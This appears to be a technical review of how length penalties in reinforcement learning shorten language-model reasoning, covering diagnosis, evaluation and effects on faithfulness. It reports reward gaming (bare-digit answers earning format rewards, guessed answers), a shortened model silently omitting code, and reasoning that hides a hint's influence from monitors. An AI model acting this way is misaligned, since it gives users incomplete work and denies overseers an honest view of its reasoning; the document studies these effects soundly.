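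Nohara and colleagues' comparison is more neutral because they were not proposing a method of their own. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with Arora and Zanette's penalty, ALP and DRPO, each at several strengths, with a limit of about 16,000 tokens. All three produced similar curves, with accuracy rising with average length up to an intermediate point, then levelling off or falling. This weakens the case that DRPO fixes a basic flaw in the other penalties, although it could still have a modest advantage at a given length.

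ALP penalises wrong answers too, but Nohara and colleagues do not describe a collapse like the one in Lee and colleagues' experiments. One possible reason is that Nohara's setup follows DAPO, which discards groups whose answers are all wrong or all correct. The trainer would then have removed the groups in which normalisation cancels the penalty's coefficient.

In some cases a moderate penalty improved accuracy. With ALP, Qwen3-4B-Base reached 24.7% on AIME 2024 at about 6,600 tokens, compared with 19.5% at over 12,000 tokens without a penalty. With Qwen3-1.7B, training without a penalty matched or slightly outperformed the best ALP setting. The best strength varied between models and methods, so a coefficient from one published run is only a starting point for tuning another model.

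## Diagnosing reasoning that shrinks during training

Reasoning can shrink even when the reward has no length term and outputs are far below the token limit. It also shrank under summed certainty in the paragraph-revision experiments, where the length penalty applied only to the answer. The cause therefore can't be determined from a falling length curve alone. In the cases below, accuracy improved, worsened or barely changed, although the length curves were similar.

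### Yes-or-no judgments about content

*LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct to check content for Netflix. Each of the four tasks asks a yes-or-no question, such as whether a user's query violates sensitivity guidelines. The reward was 1 if the model's answer matched the human annotators' label and 0 otherwise, regardless of reasoning length. Outputs could run to 8,192 tokens.

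The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no". The first two columns for each model show results before training, first for prompts without reasoning and then for prompts with it.

| Task | Qwen, no reasoning | Qwen, reasoning | Qwen after GRPO | Mistral, no reasoning | Mistral, reasoning | Mistral after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of queries | 0.748 | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.707 | 0.724 | 0.765 |
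| Sensitivity of responses | 0.561 | 0.520 | 0.493 | 0.555 | 0.646 | 0.672 |
| Quality of text responses | 0.458 | 0.512 | 0.558 | 0.402 | 0.465 | 0.490 |
| Quality of suggested titles | 0.544 | 0.539 | 0.519 | 0.505 | 0.518 | 0.535 |

Output length dropped sharply after about 70 of 400 training steps. The study describes the reasoning as collapsing towards zero, but Qwen's average length fell only from about 300 tokens to 170 on query sensitivity and from about 280 to 150 on suggested titles. Mistral improved on all four tasks, but the study doesn't report its lengths separately, so it is unclear whether Mistral kept its reasoning.

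The study's explanation is that the policy improved faster by guessing the label directly than by reasoning first. The query results fit this, since Qwen ended at almost exactly the score it had without reasoning before training. The response sensitivity results don't fit, because Qwen had scored higher without reasoning, so losing the reasoning should have raised its score, but the score fell.

A mismatch between reward and metric may have contributed. The reward counts correct labels, while macro-F1 gives "yes" and "no" equal weight. If 90% of the labels are "yes", a policy that always answers "yes" is right 90% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 0.47. The study does not report the share of each label, but one of its models had 90.6% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.851 on query sensitivity, and a gap that large suggests one label was much more common.

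Making the outputs longer again did not by itself restore quality. The study tried three length rewards on Qwen, with these results for query sensitivity:

| Added reward | Tokens | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus that keeps growing with length | 8,192 | 0.210 |
| Penalty for falling short of 1,000 tokens | about 990 | 0.760 |
| Bonus for length, only if the label is correct | about 980 | 0.851 |

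The first reward produced repetitive nonsense up to the token limit. The second produced coherent filler followed by a guess. With the third, outputs were as long as with the second but the score was 0.09 higher, so length alone is a poor indicator of whether the reasoning is useful.

As printed, the third reward drops at its target of 1,000 tokens, so anyone who copies it should check the formula there. A correct answer shorter than 1,000 tokens earns 1 plus 0.0002 for each token it contains, and any other correct answer earns 1. A correct answer of 999 tokens therefore earns 1.20, and one of 1,000 tokens earns 1.00.

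### Audio questions

In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to answer questions about recordings, and its accuracy rose as its reasoning shrank. With plain GRPO, the model earned 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for putting the required tags around its reasoning and answer. Output length held steady briefly, then fell to almost nothing by the end of training at step 400.

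Yu and colleagues compared this run with their own method, in which a second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also scores the reasoning against criteria for each question. The figures are percent accuracy on three benchmarks.

| Training | MMAU | MMAR | MMSU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.2 | 56.7 | 60.6 |
| Plain GRPO | 75.2 | 62.2 | 63.1 |
| Scored reasoning, no length penalty | 77.2 | 64.6 | 65.2 |
| Scored reasoning, length penalty | 78.0 | 65.8 | 65.9 |

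Plain GRPO beat the untrained model on every benchmark, so the model did not need long reasoning to improve. Longer reasoning might have added about three more points, but that gain could also come from Gemini's feedback. When a weaker model wrote and judged the criteria, the trained policy scored below plain GRPO.

The reward for using the tags does little to keep the reasoning from shrinking, because a few words between them earn the same 0.1 as a full analysis. In the complete method, the criteria have a total weight of 0.5, and the length penalty deducts 0.15 for every 256 tokens. With five equally weighted criteria, meeting one more adds 0.10, which offsets the penalty on about 170 tokens. Reasoning that meets another criterion in fewer tokens than that raises the total reward, so the reward favors keeping it. Length stayed stable under this combination, but it grew without stabilizing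 when Yu and colleagues removed the penalty.

### Why reasoning can disappear even when it helps

Reasoning has to improve the answer enough to outweigh its risks. One risk is a dead end, which *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) describes as a point from which the policy is unlikely to reach the right answer. Endless repetition is an example.

Suppose that every 100 tokens carry a 1% risk of a dead end. A policy that reasons for 1,000 tokens avoids dead ends in 90.4% of rollouts, and one that reasons for 100 tokens avoids them in 99%. If the long policy is right in 85% of the rollouts that avoid dead ends and the short policy in 80%, their average rewards are 0.77 and 0.79. Training then favours the short policy, even though longer reasoning gives more accurate answers when it avoids a dead end. The long policy would need to be right in about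 88% of those rollouts to match the short policy's average reward.

If the reasoning has no effect on the answer, even a tiny risk of exceeding the output-length limit is enough to make the reasoning shrink. Reasoning is most likely to have no effect where the model can already answer from the prompt or where the label is easy to guess.

### A format reward that bare digits can earn

Designers often add a small reward for correct formatting, because a weak model may produce almost no correct answers to learn from. In *Reasoning Under 1 Billion*, Le, Do and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on GSM8K with two such rewards, one for including an integer and one for using the required tags. Correct answers earned a separate reward, and outputs were limited to 200 tokens in every run.

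In one plain GRPO run, outputs shrank to little more than digits while the integer reward rose sharply. Le and colleagues report that collapsed outputs can be as short as ten tokens. In a run with an additional reward based on length, outputs instead grew to the maximum length early in training, and none of the rewards improved.

A format reward can favour bare digits over reasoning. In this example, a correct answer earns 1 and a well-formed integer earns 0.5. If the policy reasons, it is right 28% of the time and formats half of its answers properly, so it averages 0.28 + 0.25 = 0.53. If it writes only a number, it is right 5% of the time but always well formed, so it averages 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55. In a GRPO group with no correct answer, the format reward is the only source of advantages. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels the format reward's weight, as it does for a length penalty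 on wrong answers.

The 200-token limit may have contributed, since short outputs always finish within it. But the same plain GRPO method did not collapse when Le and colleagues trained without the integer reward on a harder dataset, in which many answers are not integers. Because the dataset changed along with the reward, this result supports the integer-reward explanation but doesn't prove it.

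Averages can hide such failures. After training on GSM8K, the three plain GRPO runs averaged 27.5% on that benchmark, close to the starting model's 27.8%, but the standard deviation between runs was 6.3 points. With the same rewards, Falcon3-1B-Instruct quickly learned to earn the format rewards without getting more answers right, and its accuracy fell from 32.9% to 10.9%. A designer should therefore plot each reward and each run separately.

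### One problem with a guessed answer

Rewarding correctness alone can also reinforce bare answers if the policy guesses right. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks the final answer, to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one problem at a time. Each step used eight rollouts. On one geometry problem, the policy earned the reward by writing only "40" in a box.

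If only one rollout in a group of eight is correct, it gets an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. When the correct rollout is a guess and the other seven are reasoned attempts, the update reinforces guessing and discourages reasoning.

| Measure | Step 1 | Step 58 |
|---|---|---|
| Average output length, tokens | 510.7 | 45.7 |
| MATH-500 accuracy | 65.0% | 48.4% |
| AMC accuracy | 39.8% | 25.3% |
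| OlympiadBench accuracy | 30.7% | 21.9% |

Most of the shortening happened in the first 20 steps, before accuracy on the benchmarks fell. The study therefore recommends length as an early warning. But it chose this run as an example of harm, so the result does not show how often an early drop in length precedes a loss of accuracy. The study trained on each of ten hard problems separately, and training on some of them improved the model.

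Another sign was that the policy needed a much greater KL divergence from the starting model to reach a high reward on a representative hard problem than on an easy or medium one. A normal run mixes thousands of problems, which dilutes the effect of a single guess. The risk is probably higher when many prompts have easily guessed answers, such as small whole numbers or a choice among four options.

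### Does dividing by output length shorten reasoning?

GRPO's original objective divides each output's contribution by its number of tokens, so each token in a long output has less effect on the update. Zichen Liu and co-authors argued that this makes wrong answers longer and right answers shorter, and they proposed Dr. GRPO, a variant without the division.

Fatemi and colleagues object that a longer response also adds more terms to the numerator. At an advantage of −1, 500 tokens give −500/500 and 2,000 tokens give −2,000/2,000, so both equal −1 at the start of an update. This is correct for the value of the objective, but training follows the gradient, where each token's weight is still 1/500 or 1/2,000. The objection therefore does not refute the claim about individual tokens.

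Their own explanation starts from the end-of-text token. A rollout's loss contains this term for its last token τ:

−A · π(τ) / (T · π_old(τ))

A is the advantage, T is the length, and π and π_old are the token's probabilities under the current policy and the policy that generated the rollout. If A is negative, lowering π(τ) lowers the loss, so the policy becomes less likely to stop at that point; if A is positive, it becomes more likely to. The direction of this change does not depend on T, so it is the same under Dr. GRPO.

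A negative advantage makes the stop token less likely, but this does not determine what happens to average length. It also makes every other token in the rollout less likely, including any that began a long detour.

A further theorem compares two correct answers with the same advantage, one short and one long. It treats the first token of each as the choice that leads to the rest. If the policy picks the short answer with probability p and the long one otherwise, a simplified version of the calculation gives an average push towards the short answer in proportion to

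p(1 − p) · A · (1/T_short − 1/T_long)

For answers of 500 and 2,000 tokens, the last factor is 0.0015, so training favours the short answer. Without the division by length, both fractions become 1 and the preference disappears. The theorem therefore relies on the same division that is the cause in the earlier account. The full version also includes a factor that depends on the model's internal structure. Fatemi and colleagues judge this factor to be minor, based on their experiments.

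Both accounts predict that correct answers will get shorter under the original objective. Neither makes the division a likely explanation for Qwen's poor results on the Netflix tasks. *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* also reports a run with Dr. GRPO, but not its output lengths. The query score was 0.758 after that run, compared with 0.749 after GRPO and 0.805 before training.

### Comparing the lengths of right and wrong answers

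Right answers are often much shorter than wrong ones even before any further training. Fatemi and colleagues measured these average lengths in tokens:

| Model | MATH-500, right | MATH-500, wrong | AIME24, right | AIME24, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 3,518 | 11,519 | 7,462 | 14,269 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3,204 | 10,436 | 6,953 | 14,576 |
| Phi-4 | 529 | 1,107 | 932 | 1,333 |

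They interpret the pattern as a link between conciseness and accuracy. But problem difficulty can create the same pattern, because hard problems need more steps and produce more errors. Suppose half the problems are easy, with 1,000-token answers that are right 95% of the time, and half are hard, with 5,000-token answers that are right 20% of the time. Right answers then average about 1,700 tokens and wrong ones about 4,800, even though length doesn't affect accuracy on any single problem.

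A diagnosis must compare the lengths of right and wrong answers to the same prompt, because GRPO computes advantages within that group of answers. If right answers are shorter in most groups, rewarding correctness alone can shorten the outputs. A length difference that exists only between prompts cannot directly cause this shortening.

### Problems that every rollout fails

PPO and GRPO can change output length in opposite directions on problems that the policy never solves. Fatemi and colleagues used PPO to train the 1.5B model on four olympiad problems that it had failed to solve even with extensive sampling, so every rollout earned a reward of −0.5. Outputs grew longer as the loss fell.

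PPO passes the final reward back to earlier tokens, multiplying it at each step by a factor λ that is often 0.95. In a long output, these contributions add up to about 1/(1 − λ) times the final reward, or 20 times when λ is 0.95, regardless of length. If the final reward is −0.5, the average per token is about −0.010 for 1,000 tokens and −0.005 for 2,000. The policy can therefore reduce its loss by writing more, even if it never finds the answer.

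GRPO gives all these rollouts an advantage of zero, so only the KL term contributes to the gradient. In a GRPO run on unsolvable problems, Fatemi and colleagues found that the length of the shortest response collapsed, and they attribute this to the KL term. The evidence is weak, because a single unusual output can set the minimum. The KL term also penalizes moving away from the starting model, so it should pull average length back towards its original value, not below it.

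*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* likewise found that the KL term dominated the update on 190 problems whose 512 sampled answers were all right or all wrong. It concluded that the term mainly kept the policy close to its starting point. Shrinkage caused by the KL term is therefore possible but not well established. This is easy to test, because the trainer can skip groups with identical rewards.

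### Shortening that removes waste

Fatemi and colleagues cite two earlier papers in saying that training on mathematics often shortens outputs at first without lowering accuracy. They also point to repetition, unnecessary code and stray changes of language in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, all of which a model could drop without harm. Lee and colleagues' length-penalty experiments are consistent with this. In the run rewarded only for correctness, outputs on MATH-500 became about a quarter shorter with no loss of accuracy.

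Fatemi and colleagues propose using this effect deliberately. They first train on hard problems to improve the model, then on a small set of problems that it solves at least occasionally. In the second phase, correct answers with positive advantages become more common, which should shorten outputs according to their theorems. They report much shorter reasoning with equal or better accuracy.

Shortening may be harmful even if accuracy stays steady during the first drop in length. In the run with the guessed geometry answer, accuracy held at first and fell later. Evaluation therefore has to continue after length levels off, and it should include hard problems, where lost reasoning is most likely to matter.

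### What to log and how to test the cause

The trainer should record the length of the reasoning, the length of the answer, and the share of rollouts that the limit cut off. Some training libraries also report the average length of only the rollouts that ended on their own. This average can fall even if the policy is not writing less, because long rollouts have started to reach the limit and are no longer counted.

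Other useful measurements are the share of outputs that copy the input unchanged, the share of groups whose rollouts all get the same reward, entropy, and the length of right and wrong answers to the same prompt. If the reward has several parts, each needs its own curve. Saving a fixed sample of complete rollouts every few steps lets you repeat the tests later.

One way to test whether reasoning affects the reward is to compare the current policy's scores with and without it. The policy first answers a few hundred prompts as usual, writing its reasoning and then its answer. It then gets the same prompts with an empty reasoning block already in place and writes only the answer. Both sets are scored with the training reward. If the average is 0.62 with reasoning and 0.61 without, the reward gives little pressure to preserve the reasoning. If the average without reasoning is 0.35, the reasoning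 does raise the reward, and something else is probably shortening it.

With 200 prompts and one answer each, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so it is better to sample several answers per prompt. If empty reasoning blocks were rare in training, the policy may also do badly because the format is unfamiliar. Running the test on the starting model and on several checkpoints shows whether the effect of the reasoning changes during training.

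Several rows of the table can apply to the same run. If a test requires more training, that training should start from a checkpoint saved before the length fell and change only the setting being tested.

| Pattern in the logs | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged copies become more common and answers approach the length of the source | The reward ranks copies above the policy's edits | Score the source and compare it with the average sampled edit for each prompt |
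| Reasoning shrinks while the answer keeps its length and the reward holds or rises | Reasoning adds little to the reward | Blank out the reasoning and score the new answers |
| The format reward rises but correctness does not, and outputs become bare answers | A bare answer can earn the format reward | Resume training with the format reward only for correct answers |
| The share of cut-off rollouts falls together with length | The hard limit favours outputs that finish | Resume training with a higher limit |
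| Wrong answers shorten fastest, especially in groups with no correct answer | A length penalty favours short wrong answers | Resume training without the length term for wrong answers |
| Right answers are shorter than wrong ones to the same prompt, and there is no length term | Correctness favours shorter answers, and dividing by length may add to this | Resume training with the loss averaged over all tokens in the batch |
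| Many groups have identical rewards and the KL term dominates the loss | The KL term drives the update | Skip these groups |
| Entropy falls first and rollouts become nearly identical | Entropy collapse | Resume training with a higher upper clipping threshold |
| Rare successes are much shorter than failures, and KL divergence grows quickly | Lucky guesses earn the reward | Read the rewarded outputs, then resume training without the prompts that reward guesses |
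| Length falls early and levels off, and accuracy holds on hard problems | The policy has dropped unnecessary text | Compare repeated attempts at hard problems with those of the starting model |

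## Testing a model after its reasoning has been shortened

A designer can determine whether a shortened model now writes too little or still writes more than it needs by sampling many answers to each problem. A benchmark score alone is not enough, because policies at both extremes can have the same average accuracy but make different kinds of errors.

### Single answers and the most common answer

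Nohara and colleagues (ICML 2026) found that accuracy peaked at an intermediate output length with several length penalties, and also when they trained a model on code. They sampled 64 answers to each competition problem and 16 to each MATH-500 problem, then recorded how often the most common answer to a problem was right and how many answers differed from it. The most common answer continued to become more accurate as outputs grew longer, even where the accuracy of single answers had levelled off or fallen.

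In this invented example, three policies answer two problems ten times each:

| Outputs | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Single answers right | Most common answer right | Answers outside the most common group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 3 right, 4 with one shared error, 3 with other errors | 2 right, 4 with one shared error, 4 with other errors | 25% | 0 of 2 | 60% |
| Medium | 10 right | 4 right, 6 with one shared error | 70% | 1 of 2 | 20% |
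| Long | 7 right, 3 with different errors | 5 right, 5 with different errors | 60% | 2 of 2 | 40% |

The short policy gives no answer consistently, and its most common answer is wrong. The long policy's most common answer is right on both problems, but it produces stray answers, meaning ones other than its most common, more often than the medium policy does. On MATH-500, two of the three models that Nohara and colleagues trained followed this pattern, with the fewest stray answers near the length at which single answers were most accurate. On the third, Qwen3-4B-Base, the share of stray answers rose with length throughout.

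*When More Is Less* (Wu et al., 2026) analyses how errors accumulate across reasoning steps, and advises matching length to the task's complexity and the model's ability. Suppose a calculation has twelve operations. A model that does four at a time gets each step right 85% of the time and finishes correctly in 61% of attempts (0.85³). Doing two at a time, with 96% accuracy per step, raises the success rate to 78%. Doing one at a time, with 97% accuracy per step, lowers it to 69%, because every additional step is another chance to miscopy a number. Such slips can lead to many different wrong answers, which may be why the right answer can remain the most common.

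Nohara and colleagues tested two simpler explanations on their 1.5B model. Doubling the evaluation limit to 64,000 tokens did not remove the decline at the long end, so cut-off outputs were not the main reason for it. The poor results at the short end also remained when runs were compared after equal computing time, which gave the heavily penalised policies more training steps.

On AIME 2025, the hardest benchmark, accuracy for two of the models rose with length over the whole range, from 27.4% to 35.6% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 13.3% to 21.5% for Qwen3-4B-Base. A length chosen on easier problems could therefore be too short for hard ones.

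The best length also depends on how people will use the model. If it answers each question once, the accuracy of single answers matters. If a program samples several answers and takes the most common, a policy with longer reasoning may do better, although the comparison should give both policies the same total number of tokens. Shortening can raise the accuracy of single answers while lowering the accuracy of the most common answer.

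### Collapse after 1.6-fold compression

In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026) shortened a model's reasoning so far that it destroyed the policy. Their method labels passages in each rollout as "core" if the model gave their tokens probabilities that were unusually high for that rollout. When a correct rollout exceeds a length budget, which tightens during training, the method puts pressure only on the other passages.

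Excessive shortening can end in a sudden increase in length. On Qwen3-0.6B-Base and DeepScaleR-1.5B, average length fell for several hundred steps without trouble. It began to fluctuate sharply when the initial average was about 1.6 times the current one, at step 355 for the smaller model and step 455 for the larger. Length partly recovered, then rose to the training limit of 4,096 tokens. After that, the outputs were pure repetition and accuracy was zero. A reward for correctness cannot repair this, since every rollout in a group fails.

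Zeng and colleagues interpret 1.6-fold compression as a limit beyond which the reasoning no longer contains enough intermediate work to support an answer. Their main results make that number hard to take literally. After training, the 0.6B model wrote 2.9 times fewer tokens, and its average accuracy rose from 40.7% to 42.3%. The 1.5B model wrote 2.8 times fewer tokens, and its average accuracy fell from 59.6% to 56.1%. The 4B model's output fell during training from about 3,700 tokens to between 1,600 and 1,800, a more than twofold reduction, and the model remained stable.

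Part of the discrepancy may come from the training limit, which cuts off long outputs and so hides their full length at the start of training. Suppose half of the initial rollouts would take 2,000 tokens to finish and half would take 8,000. Their true average is 5,000, but with a cutoff at 4,096 the logged average is 3,048. If the two halves later shrink to 1,000 and 2,800 tokens, the logged compression is 1.6-fold, while the true compression is 2.6-fold.

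Logs can also be misleading in the other direction. Nohara and colleagues tried a method that trains only on the shortest half of each group. Its outputs at first looked shorter than those of an ordinary run, but only because the log averaged just the outputs that the method kept. Across all samples, the method did not shorten outputs.

It is also uncertain whether compression caused the breakdown. Zeng and colleagues saw the same end state, repetition up to the limit, in two instruction-tuned models that they trained with plain GRPO and no length pressure. The number format may also have contributed. They generated rollouts in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps few digits, and Nohara and colleagues report that training with this format diverged in both of their runs on the model from which DeepScaleR-1.5B derives. In those runs, the software that generated the rollouts and the software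 that trained on them computed noticeably different probabilities for the same tokens. A more precise 16-bit format reduced the difference and made training stable.

Training the same two models without compression for at least as many steps would help separate these causes. Zeng and colleagues report a plain GRPO baseline with 42.3% accuracy at 4,461 tokens, apparently for the 0.6B model, judging by the neighbouring figures. This result is evidence against a general fault in their setup, but they do not say how long the run remained stable.

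### A model that reached 15% of its original length

In early 2026, two researchers used Arora and Zanette's penalty on long correct answers to shorten Qwen3-4B's output much further, to about 15% of its original length. They saw no repetition or other signs of collapse.

| | Collapse in the small models | Qwen3-4B experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 0.6B and 1.5B | 4B |
| Length reached without collapse | about 63% of the original | about 15% of the original |
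| Basis of the length figure | Average of training rollouts, cut at 4,096 tokens | Output tokens, with median reasoning length on MATH-500 as the usual measure |
| Length pressure | Tokens outside core passages, beyond a tightening budget | Whole correct answers, relative to other correct answers |
| Training steps | Collapse at 355 and 455 | 160 for the shortest version |

Training time may explain as much of the gap as model size. The Qwen3-4B run ended well before the steps at which the smaller models broke down. Several of Lee and colleagues' runs with length penalties also collapsed only after step 400.

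The Qwen3-4B setup was also gentler in two respects. It did not divide by the group's standard deviation, so small differences in length produced small advantages. It also used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. Zeng and colleagues mention no such restriction for their reinforcement learning runs.

There is limited evidence that the shortened model kept its abilities. The researchers report that a moderately penalised version had steady accuracy on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, with one answer per problem at each checkpoint. If the true accuracy is 65%, each score has a standard error of almost 9 percentage points. They report no such score for the version at 15%, and attempts to make its reasoning even shorter damaged the model's abilities. A fair comparison would require training a small and a larger model with the same penalty for the same number of steps, and measuring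 length without a tight cutoff.

*When Compression Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) found that models trained to imitate compressed reasoning kept at least 90% of their original accuracy over a wide range of compression, then deteriorated quickly beyond it. Accuracy was more sensitive to compression on mathematics than on general questions, and models tolerated more compression when their teachers wrote long reasoning.

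When Zeng and colleagues deleted low-confidence passages from a teacher's reasoning and trained models to imitate what remained, accuracy fell by 33 to 51 points. The deletion had removed over 90% of phrases such as "Wait" and "Let me re-check". One model chose the right method for a divisor problem, but got 234 instead of 284 when adding the divisors and did not check the sum. A confidence score would have missed the failure. Repetition is easy to predict, so wrong outputs from these models had a higher share of confident tokens than right ones.

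### How much room the original model gets

A tight token limit during evaluation can make a shortened model look better than it is, because it cuts off the original model's outputs. Zeng and colleagues evaluated all versions at 8,192 tokens in their main comparison and concluded that their method causes essentially no loss of accuracy. In a separate experiment, they report much higher scores for the unmodified Qwen3-4B. They state the same limit there, but the average output length of 8,728 tokens exceeds it, so the actual limit must have been higher. The table gives accuracy in percent for both evaluations and for the two variants of their method. The KL variant acts on the KL term and on token probabilities, and the RS variant acts on the advantages.

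| Version of Qwen3-4B | AIME 2025 | AMC | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, limit of 8,192 | 30.0 | 72.3 | 92.0 | 55.4 | 6,132 |
| Original, apparently more room | 60.0 | 84.3 | 95.8 | 68.4 | 8,728 |
| Shortened, KL variant | 33.3 | 66.3 | 88.2 | 56.1 | 1,886 |
| Shortened, RS variant | 30.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 | 58.1 | 2,026 |

The shortened models lose almost nothing compared with the first row. They score 10 to 18 points below the second row on AMC and OlympiadBench, and they fail about half of the AIME problems that the original could solve. Other settings may have differed between the two evaluations, and AIME has only 30 problems, but the shortened models also score lower on the larger sets.

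With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the original model averaged 31.9% over the four benchmarks, compared with 61.0% and 62.3% for the shortened models at about the same average length. Training had therefore taught the model to finish its work in fewer tokens, which a cutoff alone cannot do.

Zeng and colleagues cut off the outputs of six large models and found that AIME scores fell to zero first. This result shows how much those models write on hard problems, but it does not establish how short their reasoning could become with training.

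### Skipped work outside mathematics

The two researchers who trained Qwen3-4B also looked for shortcuts on tasks unlike the training problems. One task was to count the spelling errors in a text of 2,500 tokens that contained a single error, "independant". The original model usually went through the text word by word and was right in 94% of about 100 attempts. After 100 training steps with a moderate penalty, it was right in 84%. In half of the failures, it had considered the text one paragraph at a time and reported no errors.

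The 10-point difference is 2.3 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But all the attempts used one text, and the comparison was with the model before any reinforcement learning, so it does not isolate the effect of the penalty. When asked to work step by step, the model with shortened reasoning returned to the word-by-word method, so it had kept the ability but no longer used it by default.

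The second task was to move a method out of a Python class, turn it into a standalone function, and return the complete, working code. The researchers sampled 50 answers per task from three versions of the model: the original, one trained without a length penalty, and the one shortened to 15% of the original length. The shortened version did much worse on two tasks. When moving the method, it wrote the new function correctly and copied the class up to where the method had been, but often stopped there.

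In these two tasks, none of the methods after the point where the model stopped writing needed any change. To test whether this mattered, the researchers reordered the methods so that a later one had to call the new function, and performance recovered fully. Apparently, the model left out the remaining code when it only had to copy it, but kept writing when there was still something to edit. A language model that read the reasoning could not detect the omission because the reasoning did not mention it.

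The researchers consider this a mild form of laziness, since the output included the essential changes. But the answer is incomplete for a user who replaces the old file with the output, because the missing methods would break the program.

The length penalty counted tokens in both the reasoning and the answer. In mathematics problems, a short answer loses no reward as long as the result is right, so training did not discourage short answers. Penalising only the length of the reasoning might have prevented them, but the researchers did not test this.

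Other checks showed smaller changes. On 2,500 requests related to fraud and deception, the penalised versions of three models refused curtly about 3 to 8 percentage points more often, and refused with an explanation less often. Overall compliance hardly changed. In 100 ordinary conversations, a judging model found no clear difference in invented facts, confusion, tone or the amount of information.

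### Whether the reasoning still reveals an outside influence

People also read a model's reasoning to find out why it gave an answer, such as whether it followed the evidence or the user's opinion. Shortening the reasoning could remove the sentence that reveals this, and experiments have had conflicting results on whether it does.

The Qwen3-4B researchers asked 5,000 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a professor's preference for one option. They kept the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option, and measured the share in which its reasoning gave the hint as a reason. This share rose roughly in line with the amount of shortening, in Qwen3-4B and in two models with seven and eight billion parameters. In the most heavily penalised version of Qwen3-4B, about 59% of the increase remained after the researchers adjusted for the shorter outputs.

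Arora and Zanette had reported the opposite, a decline, for the same penalty. They searched the reasoning for words such as "Stanford" and "professor", so a sentence that mentions the professor's view and then promises to think independently counts as a match, even though it denies the influence. The later researchers largely reproduced the decline with this keyword search, but the same models showed an increase when the researchers instead asked whether the reasoning relied on the hint. Moving the hint within the prompt also changed the rates considerably.

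Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) used other models and cues in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*. They trained with ThinkPrune's hard limit, L1's target lengths and Kimi's penalty. In one test, the model received information about a user's views and then helped the user with a decision. A monitoring model judged from the reasoning alone whether those views had influenced the answer. The monitor's score runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed influences and false alarms. Even when the reasoning was up to 70% shorter, the score was at most 0.08 lower than for the original model.

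The other test added a misleading sentence, such as a claim that most colleagues favour a certain wrong answer, to 150 medical questions. Most of the trained models lost 0.1 or less. But all three models trained with L1 at a target of 512 tokens lost more than 0.2, and Qwen3-4B fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

Its reasoning often still mentioned the colleagues, but as confirmation of a medical argument. This happened in 37% of the answers that followed the cue, up from 11%. Qwen3-8B's reasoning more often left out the cue altogether. The monitor judged that the reasoning had ignored the cue in 40% of these answers, up from 6% originally.

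| | Hint experiment | Lewis-Lim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen3-4B-Thinking, Qwen3-8B, Olmo3-7B-Think |
| Length pressure | Arora and Zanette's penalty | Hard limit, target length, Kimi's penalty |
| Cue | Suggested answer to a general question | User's views, or a misleading sentence in a medical question |
| Measure | Share of switched answers whose reasoning relies on the hint | Detection of the influence, with a deduction for false alarms |
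| Result | More admissions | Little change for users' views, a clear loss for medical cues at the shortest target |

The differences between the measures could affect the direction of the result. The hint experiment scores only answers that switched, so a model that attributed every answer to the hint would score 100%. The set of switched answers also changes with training. If a model with shortened reasoning stops following hints on the questions where it used to follow them without acknowledging them, the share of switched answers that acknowledge the hint rises, even though the model's reasoning on the remaining questions is unchanged.

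Differences in the cues and penalties matter too. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that the loss on medical questions tracked how much the reasoning had shrunk relative to the original model's, rather than its absolute length. The hint experiment also shortened the reasoning heavily, so shortening alone does not explain the disagreement.

L1 is useful for comparison because one trained model can follow several target lengths. On Qwen3-4B, the monitor's score fell as the requested length dropped from 3,000 tokens to 1,000 and then 512. The weights were the same each time, so requesting shorter reasoning was enough to make the influence harder to detect. A user who needs to inspect the reasoning could ask that model for a longer version.

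Two earlier studies that Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite also had differing results. MacDermott and co-authors found that penalizing word count had no consistent effect on openness. Kaufmann and co-authors found that openness fell in toy tasks when length above a fixed limit was penalized. There is no good evidence that openness generally falls or rises, so a designer needs to test the kind of influence that matters in the intended use.

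### Predicting answers to similar questions

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also measured how well the trained model's reasoning helps predict its answers to similar cases. A predictor model receives one case, such as a patient's record, along with the trained model's answer. It then predicts the trained model's answer for a similar patient, first without the reasoning from the first case and then with it. If the reasoning raises the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 30%, because accuracy rose by 9 of the 30 points possible.

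This gain fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings. L1 shortened Olmo3-7B's reasoning by about 70% and cut the gain from 38.4% to around 21%. But Kimi's penalty shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65% and raised the gain from 29.8% to 33.1%. The 15 settings come from only nine trained models, because each L1 model appears at three target lengths.

Most of the losses came from less consistent answers. If a model gives different answers to the same question, nobody can predict its answers perfectly, however good its explanation is. Lewis-Lim and colleagues sampled ten answers per question and counted how many matched the most common one. Changes in the gain correlated much more strongly with changes in this consistency (0.87) than with changes in length (0.46).

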